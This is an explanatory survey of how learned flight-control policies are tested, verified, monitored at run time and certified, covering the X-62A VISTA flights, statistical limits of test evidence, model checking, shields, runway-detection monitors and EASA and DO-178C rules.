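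The Air Force Research Laboratory, which flew its own agents for longer-range combat, counted 12 flights between 1 and 16 December. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports a total of more than 17 hours under AI control.

DARPA reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which it did not describe. The programme had planned to fly the agents on smaller aircraft first but skipped that stage, saving a year or more.

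It could do so because the X-62A has a safety system that does not depend on the agents. According to The Air Current, the system dates from the 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches one, a *safety trip* disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but rated every test as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flight in an F-16.

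The trips let engineers test a policy before anyone has shown that it is safe. But the flights tested the policy, the trips and the safety pilot together. If a trip stops a dangerous manoeuvre, the flight ends safely even though the policy failed, so engineers have to count each such intervention as a failure to judge the policy alone.

In 2023 the agents flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The team increased the difficulty from defensive manoeuvres to head-on attacks (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The aircraft came within 2,000 ft of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which covers that distance in just over a second. The safety pilots never had to use their switch to disengage the agent during the dogfights, but this does not show whether any of the automatic trips activated.

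### From simulated targets to live sensors

The flights in 2026 replaced more of the simulation. In the HAVE HEAT project, an infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a T-38 jet and passed the data to an AI agent, which flew the X-62A into position to intercept the T-38. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* notes that the T-38 had a crew.

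Earlier tests had usually given the agents simulated target data. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that real sensor data is noisy and incomplete, and that engineers want to study one problem at a time. An agent that flies well with perfect data may still fail with a real sensor, so HAVE HEAT tested an assumption that the earlier flights had not tested.

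Two other projects on the same aircraft widened the range of agents and tasks tested. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes HAVE HOLIDAYS, which integrated an agent from an outside developer and tested stricter rules for keeping the aircraft within limits set by its users. Army Recognition reports that an agent in Have Remy flew manoeuvres to evade missiles.

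In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, converted under an Air Force programme called VENOM. The conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and the pilot can take back control with a switch. DARPA plans to use the converted F-16s to test several agents together, and expects the work to help the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programmes, which are developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters.

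It is often unclear how much of such a system is learned. On the small interceptor, a learned policy steered the aircraft and a conventional filter estimated the target's position. On the X-62A, the safety trips are conventional software that predates the agents. Lockheed Martin describes the HAVE HEAT pilot only as an AI agent and mentions training, but does not explain which of its decisions come from training and which from written rules.

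### How much a clean record proves

The argument for samples without a failure also works for flight hours. If a system flies for T hours without failing, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/T per hour. If the X-62A's 17 hours in December 2022 count as free of failures, engineers can conclude at that same confidence only that its failure rate is below about 0.18 per hour, or about one failure every six hours.

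The usual target for catastrophic failures in large airliners is about one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered a popular workaround, running several independently written programs and letting them vote. If three programs each failed independently once in 100,000 hours, two would rarely fail in the same hour. But the programmers may have made the same mistakes, and Butler and Finelli showed that ruling this out by experiment would again take far too much testing. Neural networks that imitate the same table have the same problem.

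The 3/T rule also assumes that the system stays the same throughout. Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights of the X-62A. Hours flown before a change count towards the new version only if the engineers show that the change doesn't matter. Several agents also shared the 17 hours in 2022. If four agents had flown equal shares, each would have had just over four hours, enough to support a rate below about 0.7 per hour.

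The same limit applies to HAVE HEAT. Lockheed Martin's announcement gives the number of intercepts but not the number of failed attempts. Even if all 27 attempts succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10% per attempt, or higher if the attempts were too similar to count as independent.

Researchers replying to Butler and Finelli point out that engineers rarely start out knowing nothing about a system. *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) combines test results with earlier evidence that the software may have no faults. Suppose the earlier evidence justifies 90% confidence that a system never fails in its intended use, and we know nothing about its failure rate if it does have a fault.

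After T hours without a failure, the most worrying possibility is a fault with a rate of about 1/T. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure already, and a much lower one is less dangerous. The chance of a failure in the next hour is then at most about

(0.1 × e⁻¹ × 1/T) / (0.9 + 0.1 × e⁻¹) ≈ 0.04/T

Here e⁻¹, or about 0.37, is the chance that such a fault would have stayed hidden for T hours. After 17 hours, the limit is 0.0023. Lowering the limit to one in a billion takes about 39 million hours, or about 3.7 million if the engineers start with 99% confidence instead of 90%. Prior evidence therefore greatly reduces the testing needed, but testing to this level is still impractical unless the engineers are almost certain from the start.

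A proof could supply part of that prior confidence by ruling out faults in the model. The remaining doubt is then mostly about whether the model fits the aircraft. The 90% has to include that doubt, which the proof does not reduce.

### Rare events and dangerous states

A few flights are enough to find some errors. The g-limit overshoot appeared when the pilot pulled hard, so finding it did not depend on luck. Twelve flights also have a 93% chance of revealing a difference from the model that shows up in one flight out of five, but only a 1.2% chance of revealing one that shows up in one flight out of a thousand.

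Flight tests can miss rare states, but a proof can cover a rare state in the model as easily as a common one. For example, von Essen and Giannakopoulou found a rare late-alert encounter in an early ACAS X table.

Flight tests also provide the least information about the situations in which accidents happen. The X-62A and its opponent stayed at least 2,000 ft apart in 2023, so the flights provided no data on how the agents behave at the much shorter distances of a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Engineers can let a virtual opponent come as close as they like, but they then have to trust a simulation of the other aircraft. They can also use a model checker to examine millions of collisions without risk.

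The strengths of the two methods can be written as one inequality. In any given hour,

P(failure) ≤ P(failure while the model holds) + P(the model does not hold)

A proof puts an upper limit on the first probability, but the second depends on the real world, so only real-world evidence can limit it. Suppose a proof shows that the first is below one in a million per hour, and the aircraft has flown 17 hours without leaving the model. We still know only that the total is below about 0.18 per hour, and almost all of that comes from the second probability.

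Flight tests can do better than this for the second term because they measure how close the aircraft came to the model's limits. If the model allows an overshoot of 0.5 g, a largest measured overshoot of 0.1 g gives engineers more reason for confidence than one of 0.49 g, although both are within the limit. Turning this margin into a probability requires an assumption about how often much larger overshoots occur.

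### Checking an agent's rules in every case

Webster, Cameron and colleagues combine a model checker with a flight simulator in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*. Their aircraft exists only in simulation. A hand-written program called the Executive makes its high-level decisions, such as when to take off and when to avoid another aircraft. The program consists of explicit rules, each with a condition and a list of actions.

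The team checked 23 properties. Some come from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts about what a competent pilot would do. One says that two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right. The formal version is

G ( believes(intruder) ⇒ F believes(emergency avoid) )

Whenever the Executive has information that an intruder is near, it must eventually switch to its emergency-avoidance mode. The model checker runs the Executive's actual program and explores every branch, including every combination of sensor messages the environment model allows.

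This formula leaves much of the original rule to other parts of the aircraft. It doesn't include turning right, because a separate route planner chooses the turn, and Webster and colleagues assume that the planner works. They also assume that the sensors are always accurate. The formula has no deadline for the switch.

For this reason, the team built a second, more detailed model that includes distance and time, and used it to prove that the aircraft always stays at least 500 ft from an intruder. The simulator helps check whether that model is realistic. If the simulated flights differ from it, the engineers correct the model or the Executive and rerun the model checker.

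The checker also found a fault in an earlier version of the Executive, which failed one requirement. The team traced the error, corrected it and repeated the proof.

The approach depends on the Executive having readable rules and a named mode for each phase of flight. A neural network has no such modes, so engineers would have to state the properties in terms of its inputs and outputs. They could still use results from the model to guide simulator tests, and the reverse, for a learned policy. They can write the next test card from a counterexample found in a failed proof, and widen a range in the model after something unexpected happens in flight.

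### Proving one part and testing the rest

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines evidence from testing and proof in a single calculation. Engineers divide a system into components and write a *contract* for each one, which states what the component guarantees under certain assumptions. They can support a contract with simulation tests, a proof in Lean (a language in which a computer checks every step), or an assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification. The tool combines the contracts, computes a probability for the whole system, and records which evidence each claim depends on.

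The main example is a car that must brake automatically before it hits the car in front. It measures the distance with three sensors. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's is guaranteed if there is no rain or snow in the air. The camera uses a learned vision system that usually works well but has no guarantee. The software uses the median of the three readings.

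When the car in front is wide and the air is clear, the radar and the laser are both accurate. The median of the three readings is then accurate whatever the camera reports, because it can't fall outside the range between the radar and laser readings. The learned component therefore needs no verification in these conditions. Suppose the true distance is 20 m, the radar gives 19.8 m and the laser gives 20.1 m. If the camera gives 500 m, the median is 20.1 m, and if it gives 0 m, the median is 19.8 m.

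The engineers can therefore spend all their perception tests on the remaining conditions. Suppose these make up 20% of driving, and 1,000 tests there produce no failures. With 95% confidence, the failure rate in those conditions is below 0.3%, so the overall rate is below 0.2 × 0.3% = 0.06%. The same 1,000 tests spread over all conditions would show only that the overall rate is below 0.3%. Vin and colleagues also obtained stronger guarantees this way, in case studies of a braking system and a drone, than by testing each whole system with the same computing budget.

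The method also suits learned components, which developers retrain often, because only the contracts that involve the changed component need new evidence. On an aircraft like the X-62A, where engineers may update an agent and fly it again within hours, this could preserve much of the earlier work.

The result depends on its assumptions, however. If the radar fails to meet its specification in 1% of the conditions where the manufacturer guarantees it, the true failure rate could be well above 0.06%, even though the Lean proof is correct. The 20% figure also has to match real driving, since a car sold in a rainy country would spend more time outside the proven conditions. ScenicProver's tests run in simulation and cannot reveal either error, so engineers would have to measure the radar and the weather on real roads.

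## Can a run-time monitor carry the guarantee into a new situation?

*Run-time assurance* adds a check during flight to the tests and proofs completed beforehand. A monitor watches the learned policy and hands control to a simpler, verified controller when the aircraft gets close to a limit. The guarantee depends on the monitor and the simpler controller, so engineers do not have to prove anything about the policy. The guarantee carries over to a new situation if the monitor still measures the danger correctly and the simpler controller still works.

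### The safety condition

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes this design in a draft industry standard for unmanned aircraft. A *safety monitor* checks the aircraft's behaviour or the policy's outputs. When it detects a problem, a switch passes control to a *recovery function*, such as a program that brakes or turns back. An input manager checks the sensor data before the monitor uses them. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the idea in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity", and the X-62A's safety trips follow the same idea.

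The monitor may leave the policy in control only if both of these statements are true:

- Whatever the policy does during the switching delay, the system stays safe.
- From every state the system could then be in, the recovery function keeps it safe.

The delay has to include the time between two checks, because a danger may arise just after one of them.

The draft standard asks engineers to go through the intended operating conditions in a similar way. Each operating point needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the engineers have to develop it or exclude that point from operation.

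### Braking before a boundary

Suppose a drone flies at 20 m/s towards a boundary that it must not cross. Its recovery function brakes at 4 m/s², and the braking starts 0.5 seconds after the monitor acts. With speed v, delay τ and braking b, the drone needs a distance of

d = vτ + v²/(2b)

This gives 20 × 0.5 + 400/8 = 60 m, so the monitor must act at least 60 m from the boundary.

The formula does not depend on how the policy works. If the policy steered at full speed towards the boundary because it misread a building unlike any in its training, the drone would still stop in time. But the result depends on several assumptions about the drone. The table shows what happens if one is wrong and the monitor still acts at 60 m.

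| What differs from the assumptions | Distance needed | Overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Braking is 3 m/s² | 76.7 m | 16.7 m |
| The reaction takes 1 second | 70 m | 10 m |
| The policy accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay | 65.4 m | 5.4 m |

With the weaker braking, the drone crosses the boundary at 10 m/s. A heavier load or a tailwind could cause such a difference.

The engineers no longer need a proof about the neural network, but they still have to show that their much smaller model of braking, delay and position is right. Marzari and colleagues similarly argue that safety certificates that overrule a policy at run time change what must be verified without removing the need for verification. If the engineers cautiously assume braking of 3 m/s², the monitor acts about 77 m from the boundary. A drone that actually brakes at 4 m/s² then stops 17 m short of the boundary, and the monitor will sometimes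 interrupt flights that were in no danger.

### Shields that check each action in advance

A monitor for a safety limit checks a quantity such as the distance to a boundary. A *shield* uses a model checker to work out which actions are too risky in each state, and blocks them. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to do this for small grid worlds. A program writes the environment as a PRISM model, computes the risk of every action in every state, and gives the policy a list of permitted actions at each step.

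A shield also has to avoid leading the system into a dead end. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a shield *non-blocking* if every permitted action leads only to states where at least one permitted action remains. This must be true for every transition model in a given set, so the property also covers parameter changes within that set. It serves the same purpose for a shield as requiring a working recovery function does for a monitor.

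A shield that rules out danger completely can judge each action separately. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves with a very small example that this no longer works if the requirement allows a small probability of danger. In a drone version of the example, the route leads to gap A or gap B with equal probability. At each gap, the drone can either fly through, which makes a crash certain, or take a safe detour. The crash probability must be at most 0.5.

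A policy that flies through gap A but avoids gap B meets this limit, as does one that flies through B but avoids A. A policy that flies through whichever gap it reaches always crashes. When the drone reaches gap A, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done at gap B. If the shield allows the drone to fly through whichever gap it reaches, it permits the policy that always crashes. If it blocks either gap, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit. Any shield that guarantees the limit must therefore interfere with at least one policy that already meets it.

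Heck and colleagues instead build shields that permit as much as they can without breaking the limit. Their method starts with a very cautious shield and adds choices the policy has tried. It adds a choice only if the worst policy the shield would then permit still meets the limit. The method has to wait until the end of a run to add choices, because otherwise the shield could permit flying through gap A whenever the drone reaches gap A and through gap B whenever it reaches gap B, which would again permit the policy that always crashes.

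They tested this on a delivery drone with a reckless policy that crashed with probability 91.2% when it had no shield. A shield that permitted no avoidable risk allowed 16.0% of the policy's actions. The results for the new shield, estimated from simulations, were:

| Limit on crash probability | Crash probability with the shield | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
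| 20% | 19.7% | 73.3% |

The new shield was much more permissive at a limit of 20%, but at 1% it allowed no more actions than the cautious one. Aviation needs limits far below 1%, so the advantage may be small there. The guarantee also assumes engineers know the whole MDP exactly. Marzari and colleagues add that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small, discrete problems.

### Checking the assumptions of the proof

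The *ModelPlex* method turns a safety proof into a monitor. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that the monitor sits between the controller and the actuators and can replace a command with a safe fallback. The monitor checks the controller's commands and whether the real system still behaves as the proof assumes.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives a small example of checking a command. A car at position p has to stay at positions above 0, and its controller chooses a new velocity v⁺ every T seconds. The main condition that ModelPlex derives is

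p + Tv⁺ > 0

Suppose the car is at 10 m and T is 0.5 seconds. The monitor accepts a velocity of −15 m/s, because the car will be at 2.5 m when the controller next chooses. It rejects −25 m/s, which would take the car to −2.5 m. The check uses only the controller's output, so it works for a network of any size. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses such monitors as shields during reinforcement learning.

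The monitor checks the model itself by comparing successive measurements with the motion the model allows. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends this to sensors with limited accuracy. In the drone example, braking at 4 m/s² should reduce the speed by 0.4 m/s every tenth of a second. With exact readings, a reduction of only 0.3 m/s would reveal weaker braking. But if each reading can be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the difference between two readings can be wrong by 0.2 m/s, so a measured reduction of 0.3 m/s could still come from braking at 4 m/s². Over half a second, the speed should fall by 2.0 m/s with the expected braking and 1.5 m/s with the weaker braking, which are far enough apart to distinguish.

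But by then the drone has already started emergency braking and can no longer stop before the boundary. The monitor has detected that an assumption is false, but the recovery function relied on the same assumption. The drone would have to test its brakes earlier in the flight, while it still had room to spare.

An assumption monitor also misses anything that does not affect its measurements. If a second intruder approaches, the ownship and the first intruder may keep moving exactly as a two-aircraft model predicts. The monitor then raises no alarm, although the proof no longer covers the encounter.

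### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor looks for inputs that the network may not handle well. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three such detectors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- An *operating-conditions monitor* checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the ODD.
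- An *out-of-distribution monitor* checks whether the image's brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges are within the usual range of the training images.
- An *out-of-model-scope monitor* checks whether values inside the network are within the ranges recorded when the network was right.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, by a strict standard that required its outline of the runway to overlap closely with the true one. The percentages below are derived from the published results.

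| Monitor | Wrong results caught | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also wrongly rejected 31% of all images. Results on the accepted images were only slightly more reliable than results without the monitors. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected correct and wrong results at almost the same rate, so an unusual-looking image was a poor sign of an error. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors currently make a system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

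The results on damaged images depended on the type of damage. With strong defocus, the out-of-distribution monitor caught every error by rejecting every image. With medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of the images, and the monitor caught only about a sixth of these errors.

Other detectors look for more specific signs that a prediction may be unreliable. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the network internally represents the features that its prediction depends on. An image can look normal and produce a confident prediction even when those features are missing. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) checks whether the predicted points on the runway are consistent with each other. This check separated normal predictions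 from ones with points placed 184 m in front of their true positions, but these errors were artificial and large.

False alarms add up over a landing. If a monitor wrongly rejects 6.6% of images, as the out-of-model-scope monitor did, and the rejections are independent, an approach with 60 images has a 98% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring three rejections in a row would reduce this to about 2%. But at one image per second, it would also delay switching by two more seconds, during which an aircraft at 70 m/s travels 140 m. In practice, successive images are similar, so false alarms would often come in groups, and requiring three in a row would remove fewer of them.

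### Three monitors for a taxiing aircraft

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an early demonstration that combined several monitors. Collins Aerospace built the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. Like TaxiNet, its neural network estimated an aircraft's distance from the centreline.

Three conventional monitors estimated this distance separately. One used GPS, one detected the centreline in camera images, and one added up measured accelerations. A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence, and another program then commanded the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or stop. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

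The team trained networks badly to provoke failures. One network trained only on morning images had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another trained only on afternoon images had to steer at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These were a few chosen cases, so they show that the design can work but not how often it would fail. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a 2022 flight test in which Cofer and others applied run-time assurance to a collision-avoidance network.

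The order to slow down reduces needless stops, which are also a hazard because they leave the aircraft standing on the runway. At a lower speed, the aircraft needs less distance to stop, and the network and the monitors have more time to improve their estimates.

The monitors are not fully independent, however. The acceleration-based estimate needs a starting position from GPS or the camera, and drifts quickly after that. A constant acceleration error of only 0.01 m/s² produces an 18 m position error after a minute. The camera-based estimate also corrects the GPS position. If the vision software follows a painted line 3 m from the centreline, the error can spread to both other monitors.

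Separate software does not solve this problem if the sensors are shared. Ancel (2024) describes NASA drone tests in which run-time assurance operates independently of the autopilot. But if a drone's only position sensor places it 15 m too far from a boundary, an independent monitor that uses this sensor will act 45 m from the boundary instead of 60 m, and the drone will overrun it by 15 m.

### Verifying the monitor's code

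A monitor is also a program, and Goodloe, a NASA researcher, argues that it offers protection only if engineers can trust it. Copilot, a language used at NASA, lets engineers write a monitor as a short specification and translates it into C code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that proves this translation correct for each monitor.

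The tool proves by induction that the specification and the C program start in matching states, that each step keeps those states matching, and that both raise the same alarms as they run. For a simple thermostat, this required 49 small proofs. The tool also found errors in Copilot, including a function that should have returned 0 for an input of 0 but returned 1 in the C version.

NASA has flown monitors verified in this way on drones, where they warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The proofs rely on the C compiler and on the tool's model of how the compiled code behaves. They also cover only the translation from specification to C. If an engineer specifies that a drone must brake at 60 m, the tool can prove that the C program checks for 60 m, but not that 60 m is enough.

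### When there is no safe fallback

An aircraft can usually stop while taxiing but not in flight, and even on the runway stopping is not always safe. At 70 m/s, an aircraft that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 980 m to stop. If only 800 m of runway remain, the recovery function has to continue the take-off, which may be impossible if an engine has failed. Cofer lists the decisions to reject a take-off and to abandon a landing as further challenges for run-time assurance.

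Some designs avoid the problem by restricting where the aircraft flies. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, which is acceptable because it flies over unpopulated land. In another example, a learning autopilot hands over to a verified recovery function, with the pilot as a second backup. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to provide that second backup.

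Two safety limits can also require opposite actions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Dunlap, Rowanhill and colleagues, 2022) studies a neural autopilot for formation flight with one safeguard against collisions and another that keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area. Near the edge of that area, the aircraft may be able to avoid another aircraft only by leaving the area. The draft standard requires a clear order of priority for such cases, but that order only determines which limit the aircraft will break.

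Cofer also asks whether engineers can make the monitor and the backup simpler than the learned component. They can for a drone that can brake in empty air. In an encounter with several aircraft, the backup would have to find a manoeuvre that avoids all of them, which is the problem the learned policy was trained to solve.

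## What do aviation authorities accept as evidence?

Before a learned policy can fly in regular service, its developers must convince an aviation authority that it is safe. Authorities have long-established rules for what counts as evidence for ordinary software, but these rules assume that people wrote the program to meet written requirements, which is not how neural networks are made. Authorities in Europe and the United States are now working on additional rules for learned components, starting with less critical functions.

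### How conventional software gets approved

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. The FAA and EASA both accept it. The evidence it requires depends on the worst effect that a fault in the software could have:

| Worst effect | Target for large aeroplanes, per flight hour | Software level | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
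| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ or less | A | Every condition in every decision, shown to matter by itself |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ or less | B | Both outcomes of every decision |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ or less | C | Every statement |
| Minor | No calculation required | D | No minimum |

Engineers start with requirements for the system, refine them into requirements for the software, and write code to meet those. They have to *trace* each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace the code back to a requirement. They also have to test what happens when something goes wrong. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data among the conditions they examine.

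Suppose a system must warn the pilot when the landing gear is up and the aircraft is below 500 ft. Three tests are enough for this decision at Level A. The warning must sound with the gear up at 400 ft, but not with the gear up at 600 ft or down at 400 ft. The tests show that each condition can change the result by itself.

*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code these requirement-based tests run, which helps engineers find behaviour that is not in the requirements. If the program contained a line that silenced the warning at night, three daytime tests would never run it. The engineers would notice the gap and find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

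DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the software standard DO-178C, lets engineers replace some tests and reviews with formal proof. Airbus had already used proofs instead of unit tests for some of the A380's flight software. Under DO-333, engineers have to show that the method is sound and justify its assumptions, and they still need to run some tests on the computer that will run the software. If proofs replace the tests used to measure code coverage, they also have to show that the requirements are complete and that the code contains nothing the requirements don't call for.

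### What "extremely improbable" applies to

The rules for large aeroplanes require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". In official guidance, this means an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

The number comes from a rough calculation. Historically, large aeroplanes had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from failures of the aircraft's systems. That makes one in 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the risk equally among them:

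10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹

So the target applies to each failure condition, such as the loss of all pitch control, not to the aircraft as a whole. It is less strict for small aircraft, and US guidance sets it at 10⁻⁶ for the simplest single-engine aeroplanes.

Engineers calculate these probabilities mainly from hardware failure rates. They do not normally assign a failure rate to software, because nobody could fly enough hours to measure one that low. The authority instead accepts the Level A process as sufficient protection against design errors. Developers of a learned policy would therefore not have to demonstrate 10⁻⁹ statistically if they could follow an accepted process, but DO-178C alone does not provide one.

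The target also does not translate directly into a limit on near mid-air collisions (NMACs), because these can happen even when all the equipment works as designed. A common measure for collision-avoidance systems is the *risk ratio*, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. Katz and colleagues proved a bound of 0.0605 for VerticalCAS, but it covers only the risk with the system, so it does not give a risk ratio by itself.

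### Why training breaks the chain

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* explains that these methods do not carry over to neural networks because a network's intended behaviour comes from its training data instead of a list of requirements, and because engineers cannot trace a requirement to particular weights. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote the paper, work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company.

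A policy may be required never to order a climb when an intruder aircraft is just above. In hand-written code, an engineer could point to the lines that enforce this. One VerticalCAS network has about 3,000 adjustable numbers, and no particular group of them implements the requirement. Changing any one could alter the advice in many states.

Coverage fails for a different reason. A network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. The compressed ACAS Xu network could easily have passed a coverage check despite its disagreements with the table.

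Proof can repair part of this chain, for example by showing that a network never orders a climb anywhere in a given region. But DO-333 also requires the requirements to be complete, and a set of safety properties usually doesn't specify most of a policy's behaviour. Each of the ten benchmark properties for ACAS Xu restricts the advice only in certain encounters. Requiring the network to always agree with the table would be complete, but the network does not meet that requirement.

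### EASA's levels of automation

EASA is extending the conventional approach with a general framework for AI. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels, which depend on how people and the AI share decisions. The right-hand column gives illustrative examples for a collision-avoidance policy.

| Level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
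| 0 | Processes information with no link to a decision | Sorts recorded encounters |
| 1 | Assists a person who decides | Suggests a climb to the pilot |
| 2 | Acts automatically under human oversight | Commands the autopilot to climb, and the pilot can cancel |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Makes an uncrewed aircraft climb |

These levels measure automation, while the letters A to D measure how much harm a fault could do, so a policy can be low on one scale and high on the other. A collision-avoidance system that only advises the pilot would probably be at Level 1, but a pilot with 15 seconds left has little time to question a wrong advisory. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

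### Learning assurance

For the learned component, EASA adds *learning assurance* to the usual process. This is planned work to show, with enough confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished component must also meet its requirements, generalise to unseen data and be robust.

The engineers begin by stating an operational design domain (ODD) for the component. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance then asks them to:

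- show that the data are accurate, complete and suited to the intended conditions
- measure the network's performance on data that played no part in its training
- give a numerical limit on how much worse it could do on unseen data
- show that converting the trained network for the aircraft's computer does not degrade it

If the computer changes, the engineers have to work out which of this evidence is still valid. The rounding and quantisation examples show why this is necessary.

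EASA does not prescribe tools or processes for meeting these objectives, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes how to meet them as an open question. An applicant could therefore offer a formal proof, but would have to persuade EASA that it meets a particular objective. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal analysis of neural networks among the methods under consideration.

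The guidance fits *supervised learning*, in which every training example comes with the right answer. Developers can then measure how often the network is wrong on independent test cases from the same source.

An error rate measured on test data is harder to use as evidence for a planner. In an encounter with 40 decisions, an error rate of 0.1% per decision would allow up to 4% of encounters to contain a wrong advisory, and the figure does not show which of these lead to a collision. Test data can also go out of date. If a retrained policy climbs where the old one descended, the aircraft may enter states missing from the old data, so the measured error rate may not apply to the new policy.

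Reinforcement learning adds the problem that nobody supplies the right answers during training. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, wrote that there was no accepted way to certify such systems. They proposed asking applicants to show that the simulated environment and aircraft match the real ones, and that no sequence of actions leads to an undesirable state. The second condition is a closed-loop property, the kind a model checker can examine. They also argued that a retrained policy is a new model and must be certified again if its function is safety-critical.

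### The first rule proposal

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act, and intends them to maintain the current level of safety. They cover Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised learning and *unsupervised* learning, which finds patterns in data without being given answers. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that EASA will add reinforcement learning later.

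EASA says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the framework initially limits how critical an AI system can be. The framework also restricts systems that keep learning in operation, such as the controller that learned to fly the Cessna Citation from scratch during each trial.

The comment period ended in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

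Applicants do not have to wait for final rules. EASA said in its 2023 AI roadmap that certification projects were already using its concept papers through *special conditions*, which are requirements written for a design that existing rules do not adequately cover.

### Reinforcement learning and advanced automation

The most relevant document for learned planners is Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, which EASA (2026) released on 3 June 2026 for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to Level 3, including operations where the person responsible is remote or absent. A concept paper shows applicants what EASA is likely to expect, but it is not binding.

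*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an independent guide to the opening chapters of EASA's draft, describes the draft's approach to verification. EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, because there are too many possible inputs. It therefore aims for bounded and managed uncertainty instead of complete proof. Developers have to state the conditions the system can handle, show that the training data or scenarios represent those conditions well, and provide evidence that the model generalises to cases it has not seen.

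The ODD also serves as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers cannot trace an advisory to a requirement, but they can establish that it arose in conditions the system was designed for. This link is weaker than a conventional software trace, which leads to a statement of what the system should do. The ODD only establishes that the system should be able to handle the situation, so engineers need separate evidence that its advice was right. For example, the early ACAS X table gave no alert in some dangerous encounters that were well within the altitudes and speeds it was designed for.

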